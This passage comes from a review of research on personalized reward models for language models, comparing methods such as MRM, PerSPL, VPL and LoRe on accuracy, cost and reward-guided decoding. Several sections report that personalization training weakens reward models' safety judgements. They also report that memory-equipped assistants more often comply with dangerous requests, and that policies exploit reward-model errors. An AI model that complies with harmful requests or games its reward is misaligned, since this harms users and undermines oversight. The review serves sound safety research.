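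Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on book and film reviews, explanations for different levels of education, and open-ended questions, with up to 1,500 synthetic users. FSPO's answers beat unpersonalized ones 87% of the time on average. In a controlled study with real people, which covered only the open-ended questions, the rate was 70% (68% against the base model and 72% against one fine-tuned without personalization). A rate of 50% would mean no benefit, so the advantage fell from 37 points with synthetic users to 20 with real ones. This is still one of the better results in this literature, because people judged answers written by a model that had been trained on no human preferences of this kind. However, the study did not compare FSPO with the simpler method of letting people describe what they want in a sentence or two.

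### A better starting point

In factorization, a user with three comparisons gets weights that depend heavily on where the fitting began. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the starting point. Its method, meta reward modeling (MRM), has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop uses a tenth of a user's training comparisons to move the weights one step from a shared start w₀, as in Ruth's example. The outer loop tests the adapted weights on the other nine tenths and changes w₀ and the features so that the same single step would have worked better. It also puts more emphasis on users whose preferences the model still predicts badly.

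Cai and colleagues used real preferences from 1,287 PRISM participants and from 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half the people and tested on the rest. For new PRISM users, MRM was 64.9% accurate, compared with 64.2% for a shared model. For new Reddit annotators, who each supplied 50 comparisons, MRM was 69.0% accurate, compared with 67.8% for the shared model. Stronger embeddings raised MRM's accuracy slightly, to 65.2% for PRISM users and 69.6% for Reddit annotators.

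Much of this comes from the learned start. When the researchers fitted each PRISM user's weights without it, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the shared model. LoRe, which also lacks a learned start, scored the same in their tests. With so little data per person, adjusting the reward away from the average user can make predictions worse, and MRM helps partly by making more cautious adjustments.

For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, MRM predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Chance explains part of this, because each person had only about three test conversations, so some users were bound to score badly. But the figures don't rule out a minority whose tastes are opposite to everything the features capture.

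### Knowing how little one knows

Lee and colleagues have the system keep track of its own uncertainty. In their method, variational reward factorization, an encoder turns each comparison into a bell curve over possible tastes, with a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². It then combines the curves:

μ_u = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)  and  σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

Comparisons that reveal more about the user get more weight, and the variance shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If Ruth made two comparisons with means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1 and 4, the combined mean would be 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the variance 0.8. The system compares the curve with this mean and variance to those of a few shared taste profiles and derives her weights from the distances. During training, it also discounts pairs on which the profiles that fit a user disagree.

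In PRISM, one participant with 19 comparisons and another with 3 looked equally consistent, but the method gave the second a much wider curve. This makes the predicted probabilities more reliable. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it fell from 8.4 percentage points with a shared model to 2.7. Accuracy for new users improved less, from 60.2% to 61.6%.

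The encoder also finds a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while iterative methods take 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, that adds up to ten minutes instead of 23 to 32 hours.

### Learning from answers that nobody judged

Labelled comparisons are scarce, but answers are easy to generate, so *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) uses a large pool of unlabelled answers. It first trains a factorized reward model on the labelled comparisons. For each user, it then fits a curve that converts an answer's score into the probability that the user would have chosen that answer. It applies the curve to every answer in the pool, marks those with high probabilities as liked and those with low probabilities as disliked, and discards the rest. The same answer can be marked as liked for one user and disliked for another. The model is then retrained on the enlarged data.

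The obstacle is the same as in VPL. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one question, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but no fixed threshold can separate chosen answers from rejected ones, because the rejected answer to the first question scores far above the chosen answer to the second. Xu and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average of each pair towards zero, so that both pairs become 0.5 and −0.5. With the penalty, using the unjudged answers raised accuracy for users in the training set by 0.5 to 1.8 points, whereas without it, using them lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

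New users gained less, between 0 and 0.6 points. PerSPL's lead over LoRe, which uses the same kind of reward formula, is larger, but most of it remains without the unjudged answers. For new Reddit annotators in the version with 100 training comparisons per person, LoRe scored 68.4%, PerSPL scored 69.7% without the pool and the penalty, and the full method scored 70.1%.

The table gives each method's accuracy for new users, as its own developers measured it. The users in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 are simulated. Their choices follow a random mixture of reward models in PersonalLLM and of human quality ratings in HelpSteer2.

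| Method and dataset | Users | Comparisons per new user | Shared model | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM, PRISM | Real | From about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| MRM, Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Variational factorization, PRISM | Real | Varies | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| PerSPL, Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| PerSPL, Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
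| PerSPL, HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 10 | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| PerSPL, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% |

The large gains in the PerSPL rows should be discounted somewhat. On Reddit and HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues' shared model did worse than the off-the-shelf reward model whose embeddings it used, which scored 64.6% and 67.4% respectively. Cai and colleagues got 67.8% from a shared model on the same Reddit task, with an older set of embeddings. PerSPL beats that figure by about 2 points rather than 6. The Chatbot Arena result comes from only 38 people and 571 test comparisons, so a few votes could shift it. For real users, a fair summary is a gain of one to three points over a competent shared model.

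### Putting the user into words

Another group of methods replaces the weights with text. SynthesizeMe reasons over a person's past choices, writes a persona from them, and adds it to the prompt of a model that judges answers. PLUS (preference learning using summarization) trains the model that writes the summary, rewarding it when the summary helps a reward model predict the user's choices. The two models improve together. P-GenRM writes a persona and scoring criteria to suit the situation, then grades the answers by those criteria. It also draws on the preferences of similar users.

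People can read and correct text, but not a hidden vector. It is less clear whether text predicts preferences better. In Cai's tests on PRISM, even a fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe only matched the shared model, at 64.4% overall, and it did worst of all the methods on the hardest users.

### Whether this is a finer menu of personas

LoRe describes its method as a way to avoid sorting users into rigid categories. In one sense it does, because the weights can take any value in a range, so no two users need to have the same ones. However, a factorized model still represents each user only as a position on K scales that the system fixed before the user arrived. ChatGPT's menu also offers scales, for warmth, enthusiasm, layout and emoji, which users set themselves. On this view, learning a reward only automates the choice of settings.

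For example, if Ruth's two features are brevity and examples, and the system has to choose between a garden tour and a techno club described at the same length and with the same number of examples, the feature difference is d = (0, 0). The predicted probability is then 50% whatever her weights are. A thousand more comparisons would estimate those two weights very precisely, but would not add a third weight for a feature that distinguishes the tour from the club.

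We can also count how many kinds of people such a model can tell apart. Over 20 new comparisons, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of choice. A classical result in geometry limits the number that K freely chosen weights can predict over m comparisons to

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, K−1)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n. For m = 20, two features allow at most 40 patterns and six features allow 33,328. If the two weights must be positive and sum to one, the limit drops to 21, since the user is then a single number between 0 and 1.

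The best recent methods use very few features. MRM uses two, and adding more brought no noticeable improvement. PerSPL also uses two for its real users on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, and because their weights sum to one, it describes each person's taste with a single number. ChatGPT, by comparison, lets users adjust four traits independently.

PReF's human study fits the objection even more closely. PReF learned its features from synthetic users who each had two traits, drawn from seven pairs of opposites such as formal and informal or humorous and serious, giving 84 combinations. When Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the features, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal". Because they could not retrain GPT-4o for each volunteer, they had it write many answers, each under an instruction naming two random traits, and used the learned weights to pick one. The volunteers were in effect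 choosing a persona through 15 comparisons instead of from a menu. The near-indifferent group may have cared about something other than those traits, as the researchers also suggest.

The objection is too strong in one respect, because a feature depends on the question as well as the answer and so need not be a style. One feature could favour short answers to questions about train times and detailed answers to medical worries, which no preset slider can do. It could also respond to content if people's choices in the training data had depended on content. The features in these experiments look like styles largely because researchers defined the simulated users by their style preferences. Poddar's helpful and honest users differed in something more substantial, though there were only two of them.

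So more features would help, on two conditions. First, the training data must include many users' judgements of the same pairs of answers. To discover that some people like techno, the system needs some of those pairs to contain answers that differ in that respect. PRISM's participants each judged answers to their own questions, with no overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to fill the gaps with AI role-play. They say a large dataset of overlapping human judgements is still missing.

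The second condition is that each user provides enough comparisons to fit their weights. The error in the fitted weights grows roughly with the number of features divided by the number of comparisons, so doubling the features requires about twice as many comparisons for the same error. With 40 comparisons per simulated user on PRISM, PReF gained little beyond six features. MRM's two features may mean that real people differ in very few ways, or only that a few conversations provide too little data to reveal other differences, and the published results fit both explanations.

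Generated descriptions and criteria aren't limited to fixed scales, because "enjoys late club nights" needs no feature prepared in advance. But they still have to be inferred from little evidence. Singh and colleagues point out that N two-way choices can distinguish at most 2^N users, so telling 800 million people apart would take at least 30 choices, even if each were perfectly reliable and informative. If people contradicted their own taste at random one time in four, each choice would carry about 0.19 of a bit, and the minimum would rise to nearly 160. A language model can write a rich description after five choices, but most of the detail has to come from its existing assumptions about similar people, which is how Ruth ended up with the garden tour. Her summary could include techno as more than a guess only if she had chosen between two answers that differed in it.

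## A comparison of eight methods and their cost to safety and reasoning

Published gains from per-user reward methods are hard to compare because teams test them on different data and against different baselines. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on the same three datasets. The researchers, from the University of Cambridge and the AI company Cohere, built most of their reward models on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023. They also measured the loss of safety or reasoning ability that comes with fitting a model to one user's preferences, which they call the personalization tax.

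### Fourteen simulated users and five real ones

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines three pairs of opposed preferences for the dataset now called P-SOUPS. The preferences are for answers that suit either a primary-school pupil or only a PhD student in the field, that are either concise or complete, and that are either friendly and witty or unfriendly. GPT-4 acted as the annotators and judged each pair of answers by one preference at a time. Dong and colleagues count six users in the dataset, apparently one for each preference.

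The study's only real people are the five annotators who made the most comparisons in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) collected eight answers from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts and used existing reward models in place of people. Dong and colleagues used eight of these reward models as their users.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often the majority matches a user |
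|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

PersonalLLM's eight users disagree about most pairs, but usually only one or two dissent. User 8 sides with the majority only 33% of the time, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

### Room for personalization

Disagreement alone doesn't tell a developer how much a personal reward could add. Dong and colleagues therefore define the room for personalization as a gap:

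room = consistency of each person − accuracy of one shared model

Consistency is how reliably a person would make the same choice again, and it limits how accurately any model can predict that person's choices. Simulated users are built to be perfectly consistent. For real people, Dong and colleagues use a rule of thumb from psychological testing to guess that consistency is at most 90%.

On P-SOUPS, the shared model scored 49%. More training could not have helped, because a model that scores responses the same way for every user can be right for only one of two users who want opposite things.

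The summaries are different. If all five annotators judged every pair, they were unanimous on 51% of pairs, split four to one on 22%, and split three to two on 27%. A shared model that always sided with the majority would match the average annotator

0.51 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.6 ≈ 0.85

or 85% of the time. With a ceiling of 90%, only about five points would be left for a personal model to gain.

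The actual shared model reached 64% on the summaries, so the formula gives up to 26 points of room (90 − 64). It gives the same 26 points for PersonalLLM (100 − 74). Yet the best method beat the shared model by 14 points on PersonalLLM and by only 4 on the summaries. The formula treats every error by the shared model as one that personalization could fix, including errors caused by a weak model or careless labels. The summary labels are noisy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the dataset, estimates that its annotators agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons.

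### How the eight methods did

The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice after training on the largest dataset, which held between 35,000 and 100,000 pairs. Two of the eight methods don't personalise and serve as baselines.

| Method | What differs between users | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | Nothing | 51% | 65% | 62% |
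| Shared model | Nothing | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Conditional model | An ID in front of the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Retrieval | Three of the user's past choices in the prompt | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | A hidden vector | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | Examples read by a small added network | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| Individual models | A reward model trained on that user alone | 80% | 62% | 86% |
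| Personalized RM | A learned vector, with the rest shared | 86% | 68% | 88% |

Training one model per user is the crudest approach, but on the two simulated datasets it beat every other method except Personalized RM, which also learns from other users. Learning from other users added six points on P-SOUPS and on the summaries, and two on PersonalLLM. On P-SOUPS, Personalized RM beat the conditional model by 36 points, so the choice of method matters a great deal when users want opposite things. The choice mattered much less on the summaries, where individual models did slightly worse than the shared model, and the best method beat an existing reward model, used without further training, by only three points.

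Sharing helped only when there was plenty of data. With 1,000 training pairs from P-SOUPS, individual models scored 74% and Personalized RM scored 55%. With 10,000 pairs, individual models scored 79% and Personalized RM scored 83%. Even 1,000 pairs is far more than the 15 comparisons that Shenfeld and colleagues asked of their volunteers.

Retrieval did no better than guessing on any dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the small language model, and stronger models have since made much better use of examples in the prompt.

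*Personalized RewardBench* retested VPL and GPO in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, with only one question per user. On lifestyle questions, both scored about 67%, compared with 58% for a shared model trained on the same data. On art and entertainment questions, they had no advantage over the shared model. An off-the-shelf reward model of similar size, given no information about the users, beat both in all three subject areas. With so little data from each user, a better general reward model can work better than a personalized one.

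### The user who disagreed with the majority

Average accuracy conceals what happened to user 8. The next table compares user 8 with the other seven PersonalLLM users.

| Method | User 8 | Average of the other seven | Lowest of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 35% | 77% | 58% |
| Individual models | 71% | 82% | 73% |
| Personalized RM | 57% | 88% | 83% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% | 46% |

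The shared model predicted only 35% of user 8's choices correctly, so reversing all its predictions would have given 65%, which is higher than Personalized RM's accuracy for this user. Part of Personalized RM's training objective rewards accurate predictions made without the user's identity. This helps users with common tastes, but it probably shifted the model's predictions for user 8 towards the preferences of a majority that user 8 usually disagrees with. Averaged over all eight users, Personalized RM scored 84% and individual models scored 81%, so a company that looked only at the average would choose Personalized RM, even though individual models served user 8 better.

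GPO predicted user 8's preferences better than any other method but did worse than chance for two other users. Individual models did best for user 8 among the methods that improved on the existing reward model for every user. VPL scored the same as the shared model for all eight users, as it would if its hidden vector had no effect.

User 8 is a reward model with unusual scores, so the result is weak evidence of how real minorities would fare. Each of the five human annotators matched the majority at least 81% of the time.

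### Newcomers with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons

Dong and colleagues also gave the methods new PersonalLLM users who had supplied only a few pairs.

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, not adapted | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reward model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, trained further on the newcomer's pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
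| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

An individual model trained on the full data scored 85%, and GPO matched it with 100 pairs. GPO had already been trained on existing users to predict one choice from a few others. Ordinary further training, without this preparation, made the shared model slightly worse.

But these new users never contradict themselves, and real people who do would need to supply more pairs. GPO also learned nothing useful on P-SOUPS, scoring 51% with 50,000 pairs. Its fast adaptation therefore seems to depend on users who mostly agree with each other, as seven of PersonalLLM's eight do.

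### Measuring the tax

To measure the personalization tax, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, and tested it before and after training it on users' preferences. They used *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models in general. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would pass about 50% of items.

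- The safety section has 740 items. In 490, the better answer refuses a dangerous or offensive request. In the other 250, the request only sounds dangerous, such as a question about killing a stuck computer program, and the better answer helps.
- The reasoning section has 1,431 items, which pair working code with buggy code and correct mathematics with incorrect.
- The basic chat section has 358 items, which pair a thorough answer with a clearly weaker one.

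The existing model scored 92% on safety, 84% on reasoning and 96% on basic chat. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

| Training | Predicting users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Basic chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS, individual models | +15 | −10 | −7 | −20 |
| P-SOUPS, shared model | −2 | −22 | −26 | −31 |
| PersonalLLM, individual models | +15 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
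| PersonalLLM, shared model | +11 | −9 | −9 | −5 |
| Reddit TL;DR, individual models | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Reddit TL;DR, shared model | −2 | −5 | −1 | −1 |

In the paper's detailed results, the largest safety loss for individual models is 10 points, compared with the "up to 20% safety misalignment" in the abstract. The 20-point loss for these models is in basic chat. The safety loss is still serious, since it more than doubles the share of safety items the model gets wrong, from 8% to 18%.

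The shared model lost more than the individual models on all three datasets, although it doesn't personalise. So the term "personalization tax" is slightly misleading. The loss comes from training on these preferences, and giving each user a separate model reduced it. On P-SOUPS the shared model had the largest loss and no gain, because its training data was contradictory.

On the summaries, personalization caused almost no loss of safety or reasoning, but it also barely improved accuracy. Individual models gained 15 points of accuracy on both simulated datasets but lost more than twice as much safety on P-SOUPS as on the other, so the loss seems to depend on the kind of preference as well as on how much the model learns.

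### Why preferences about style can weaken refusals

P-SOUPS suggests one direct way that personalization could lower safety and reasoning scores. Suppose a reward model scores a polite refusal 1.5 points above a blunt answer to a dangerous request, which gives the refusal an 82% chance of being preferred. The model then learns from a user who wants an unfriendly manner, and it deducts two points from anything polite. The refusal now trails by 0.5 points and its chance falls to 38%, even though the user never asked for dangerous answers. Similarly, a model trained for someone who likes brevity might score a short wrong proof above a long correct one. Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they report only one safety score per model, so the lower scores could also reflect a new tendency to refuse harmless requests.

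PersonalLLM's losses need a different explanation. Zollo and colleagues simulated users with reward models that score well on RewardBench, so a model that perfectly learned such a user's preferences should also score well. But they chose answers that differ little in harmful content. Training on these answers gives a model little practice in distinguishing a refusal from a harmful reply, and the weights behind that skill can drift while the model learns something else.

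Other work supports this second route. *CSULoRA* (2026) notes that small adapters, which Dong and colleagues also used for this test, can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. It proposes correcting the adapter after training. The simpler remedy in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) is to mix some of the model's original training data into the new data so that the model keeps training on its old skills. Cai and colleagues suggest leaving the personal reward unchanged and adding a shared safety model to filter the outputs it scores highly.

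### From a worse judge to a worse answer

RewardBench tests the model that scores answers, not the policy that writes them for users. A company that trained a policy on one of these weakened reward models would probably start from one that already refuses dangerous requests. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model would preserve some of that behaviour, so the harm could be smaller than the benchmark suggests. It could also be larger, because training pushes the policy toward whatever answers score highest. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward learned from one person's narrow feedback is especially likely to contain errors that a policy can exploit.

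Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide even for ordinary reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a high-scoring reward model can produce a poor policy if the two are built on different base models. Leading reward models also scored at least 20 points lower on this harder benchmark than on the original RewardBench, so the original may miss weaknesses that a model had before personalisation.

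### What later studies found

Two studies from 2026 tested the policy itself, and they suggest a loss of general ability is avoidable. *COPE* (2026) adapted a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, over 51 interactions with users. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 60.12 to 59.93 and its scores in mathematics and instruction following rose slightly, but all three changes were within the margin of error. None of these benchmarks tests refusals, where Dong's individual models lost more.

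*ReRec* (2026) compared two ways of training a recommendation assistant. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the assistant's reasoning score fell by 15.7% and its knowledge score by 80%. After reinforcement learning, it kept its knowledge and its reasoning improved by 21.6%. The assistant learned a task rather than one person's tastes, but anyone training a personalised model faces the same choice.

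Personalization can make a model less accurate even when its weights are unchanged. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models and found that including a user profile in the prompt can lower accuracy on standard benchmarks. Asking the models to reconsider their answers removed irrelevant mentions of the profile but did not fix the deeper problems. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that models with access to a user's history sometimes repeat the user's misconceptions as facts. Its remedy checks the model's internal activity for signs that the history is distorting a factual answer and intervenes only when it finds them. This improved accuracy without making personal answers worse.

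*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety. In most categories of harm, assistants with memory complied with dangerous requests more often than the same models without it, even though the stored memories were harmless. The increase was smallest for a system that stores abstract summaries of the user and large for systems that keep detailed records of past conversations. A company could therefore reduce this risk by storing less detail, but the assistant would then have less evidence about what its user likes.

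## Whether a better per-user reward changes what the model writes

Most tests of per-user reward models measure how well they predict a person's choices, but a better reward helps that person only if it leads the policy to write better answers. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, checked whether it does for LoRe, PReF, VPL and several other methods. They found that a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers poorly predicted how well the policy wrote when using it. With policies of 3 billion parameters or more, putting a few of the user's examples in the prompt worked better than any of the rewards.

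### Why not train a policy for each user

Developers can train a policy on a personal reward by reinforcement learning, as they do with a shared reward, but Rezk and colleagues consider this infeasible for a large population. The training takes orders of magnitude more compute than adjusting a shared model's answers as it writes them, reinforcement learning is unstable, and the provider has to manage a separate adapter for every user.

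Best-of-N sampling avoids retraining the policy. The policy generates N complete answers, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The researchers reject this as too slow because the system has to generate N answers to deliver one. They choose reward-guided decoding instead, which keeps the policy's weights fixed and uses the personal reward to influence each next word.

### How the reward steers each word

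At every step, a language model gives each possible next word a probability. Reward-guided decoding takes the most probable candidates and scores each candidate v by

score(v) = log π(v | x, y) + λ · r(v | x, y)

Here x is the user's message, y is the answer so far, π is the policy's probability for the candidate next word v, and r is the user's reward for the answer once v is added. λ sets how strongly the reward counts. The system appends the word with the highest score, then repeats.

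Imagine Ruth asks how to program a drum machine, and her learned reward favours examples. The policy gives "First" a probability of 50% and "Suppose" 20%. Her reward is 0.1 for "First" and 0.6 for "Suppose", which often introduces an example. Each word's score is its log probability plus λ times its reward. At λ = 1, "First" scores −0.69 + 0.1 = −0.59 and "Suppose" scores −1.61 + 0.6 = −1.01, so the answer continues with "First". At λ = 2, the scores are −0.49 and −0.41, so it continues with "Suppose".

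If λ is too small, the reward has no effect, and if it is too large, the policy starts to write text that the reward model scores highly even when it isn't fluent. Different training runs produce rewards on different scales, so Rezk and his co-authors had to tune λ separately for each trained model. With ten candidates for each word of a 200-word answer, the reward model also has to score 2,000 unfinished answers, so a small reward model is attractive because it needs less computation.

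### Ranking answers and writing them

To rank two finished answers, a reward model only has to get their order right. Guiding a policy is harder because the reward model has to score unfinished answers, although it was trained on complete ones, and it has to be right about many candidates at every step. The decoder also picks the highest-scoring candidate each time, so it tends to choose candidates that the reward model overrates.

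Rezk and colleagues therefore measured three things. The first, ranking accuracy, is the usual test on held-out pairs. For the second, policy accuracy, they added up the decoding score over every word of each finished answer and checked whether the chosen answer got the higher total. The policy writes nothing in this test, and a large λ can produce a high policy accuracy by itself, because the reward then outweighs the policy's own probabilities in the total. For the third, they had the policy generate text and compared it with what the user had written.

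### Summaries and PRISM

The first two datasets, the Reddit summaries and PRISM, allow only the ranking measures. The Reddit dataset has 31 new users with 100 comparisons each, and PRISM has 139 with about 15 each. The ranges in the table cover policies of different sizes, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters for the summaries and from 0.5 to 7 billion for PRISM.

| Reward model | Summaries, ranking accuracy | Summaries, policy accuracy | PRISM, ranking accuracy | PRISM, policy accuracy |
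|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62–65% | – | – |
| Shared | 73.7% | 59–60% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81% | 56.5% | 57–58% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60–61% | 60.3% | 64–66% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 47–50% | 62.7% | 57–59% |
| A small network for each user | 76.8% | 50–55% | 49.7% | 58–60% |

On the summaries, LoRe ranked well and kept its advantage in the decoding score. This is the study's best result for a personal reward, on a task where people differ in simple matters of style and each supplied many comparisons. The small separate networks also ranked better than the shared model, but adding their reward to the policy's probabilities gave worse results than using the policy unchanged.

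Across all the methods, the two measures agreed only loosely. The researchers report Kendall's τ, the share of method pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. A τ of 0.08 means that the better ranker was also the better guide in 54% of the pairs, slightly more often than expected by chance.

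On PRISM, where the users are real, every personal reward model scored lower than the shared one. In the paper's main comparison, the shared model scored 77.9% and the personal ones between 52.8% and 74.3%, but that test used only one comparison per user. The gap was smaller on the full test split, shown in the table, where the shared model scored 64.5% and the personal ones between 49.1% and 62.7%. Cai's and Lee's teams each found a personal reward about one point ahead of a shared one on the same dataset. The better personal rewards therefore seem to make little difference on PRISM in either direction.

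VPL steered slightly better than the shared model with the two smaller policies (66.4% to 64.5% and 65.7% to 64.5%) and slightly worse with the two larger ones. The larger lead, 1.9 points, amounts to fewer than three of the 139 comparisons, so Rezk and his co-authors overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of the ranking results.

### Titles that researchers wrote

For the third measure, the team built Pref-LaMP from an existing collection of researchers' abstracts and titles. It has 126 new users with about 49 comparisons each. In each comparison, the chosen title is the author's own and the rejected one comes from a paper with a similar abstract. The team first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but a simple classifier could tell them from the authors' titles by traces of machine writing.

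The researchers compared each generated title with the author's real one, so no judge had to decide whether the generated title was good. They used ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share. If both titles have ten words and five of them match, the score is 50. The table shows results for the largest policy, Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows how often the same reward model that guided the writing scored the guided title higher than an ordinary one.

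| What shaped the title | Ranking accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Wins by its own reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tailoring | – | 45.5 | – |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Shared reward trained word by word (GenARM) | 83.9% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| Eight random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 | – |
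| Eight retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

The shared reward and LoRe differ by 19 points in ranking accuracy but produced equally good titles. The two versions of LoRe also differ by 19 points, and the more accurate one led to worse titles on average, although its results varied widely between training runs. At every policy size, the correlation between ranking accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative and close to zero. Policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1 no better.

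The shared reward and LoRe also scored within 0.03 points of each other at all four policy sizes. If the policy were following what each reward had learned, two rewards that rank so differently would be unlikely to lead to such similar quality at every size. Their half-point gain over no tailoring may therefore come from something in their shared decoding procedure rather than from information about the users.

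Retrieved examples give a consistent but small gain of 2.9 points over the best reward-guided method. For ten-word titles, that is about one more matching word in every three or four titles.

### How a reward model can report 99% wins

The last column of the table helps explain why earlier work on reward-guided decoding looked more successful. Researchers often used the same reward model to guide the writing and to judge whether the guided text was better.

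Suppose a reward model has wrongly learned that an author likes colons and gives every title with a colon an extra point. Guided decoding will then produce titles with colons, and the reward model will score them above ordinary titles almost every time, even if the author never uses a colon. This win rate shows that guided decoding raised the reward, as it was designed to.

In the experiment, the shared reward preferred the titles it had guided 99.9% of the time, but those titles gained half a point in ROUGE-1. GenARM preferred the titles it had guided 99.8% of the time, but they were slightly further from the authors' titles than those written without guidance. Ranking accuracy at least avoids this circularity, because the reward model doesn't help write the answers it ranks.

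### Why examples in the prompt worked this time

In-context examples failed in the eight-method comparison by Dong and colleagues, who attributed the failure to the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the largest policy in the title experiment also has 7 billion parameters, and examples already helped at 3 billion. Within one family of models, size does affect whether examples help. At 0.5 billion parameters, retrieved examples made the titles slightly worse than no tailoring (40.0 against 40.3), while the best reward-guided method reached 41.4. Reward-guided methods still did better than retrieved examples at 1.5 billion.

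The studies also used different models, numbers of examples and tasks. Dong's team used LLaMA-2 with three examples, while Rezk's used the newer Qwen2.5 with eight. Dong's model had to predict a fourth choice from three past ones, which means working out what the choices have in common, whereas a model that writes a title can imitate the titles it has been shown.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this difference matters. The researchers trained small reward models to read four of a user's past comparisons in the prompt before scoring a new answer. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons, in cases where the swap meant that the user should now prefer the other answer. The models kept 85.95% of their originally correct predictions, even though the swap had made those predictions wrong.

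The models did use the examples. On one dataset, accuracy on the training questions was 48% without examples and 97% with them, but it reached only 53% on new questions. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as what the user had asked about before. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels raised accuracy by less than a point on one dataset and lowered it on another.

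So a prompt full of comparisons may teach a small model what a user's texts look like without teaching it which ones the user liked. That is enough to imitate a researcher's titles, but it would not be enough for Ruth, because a chatbot wrote the answers in her comparisons and only her choices between them reveal anything about her.

### Writing the choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues propose to fix this with test-time training, which changes a small part of the reward model's weights for each user just before it scores an answer. For every past comparison, the update is

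W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and the rejected answer, v is a direction that raises the score, and η is the step size. After the update, new answers that resemble the chosen one score higher and those that resemble the rejected one score lower. Swapping the labels negates k⁺ − k⁻, which exactly reverses the change in the scores. In the label-swapping test, the models now changed their predictions 77.8% of the time, up from 14.05%.

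Accuracy rose too. The table shows results for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Meta reward modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The method was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting examples in the prompt, because the reward model doesn't have to process them again for each answer it scores. The results are good evidence that four comparisons contain more information than in-context reward models extract from them. But all the users were simulated and no policy generated text, so the problem that the title experiment raised remains open. A reward that ranks 75% of pairs correctly could still be a poor guide for choosing the next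 word.

### Objections to the title experiment

The reward models were small. Rezk's team used one with 135 million parameters for the summaries and one with 0.5 billion for PRISM and the titles, where it guided policies with up to 7 billion parameters. A larger reward model might have guided them better, but it would have used more compute per word.

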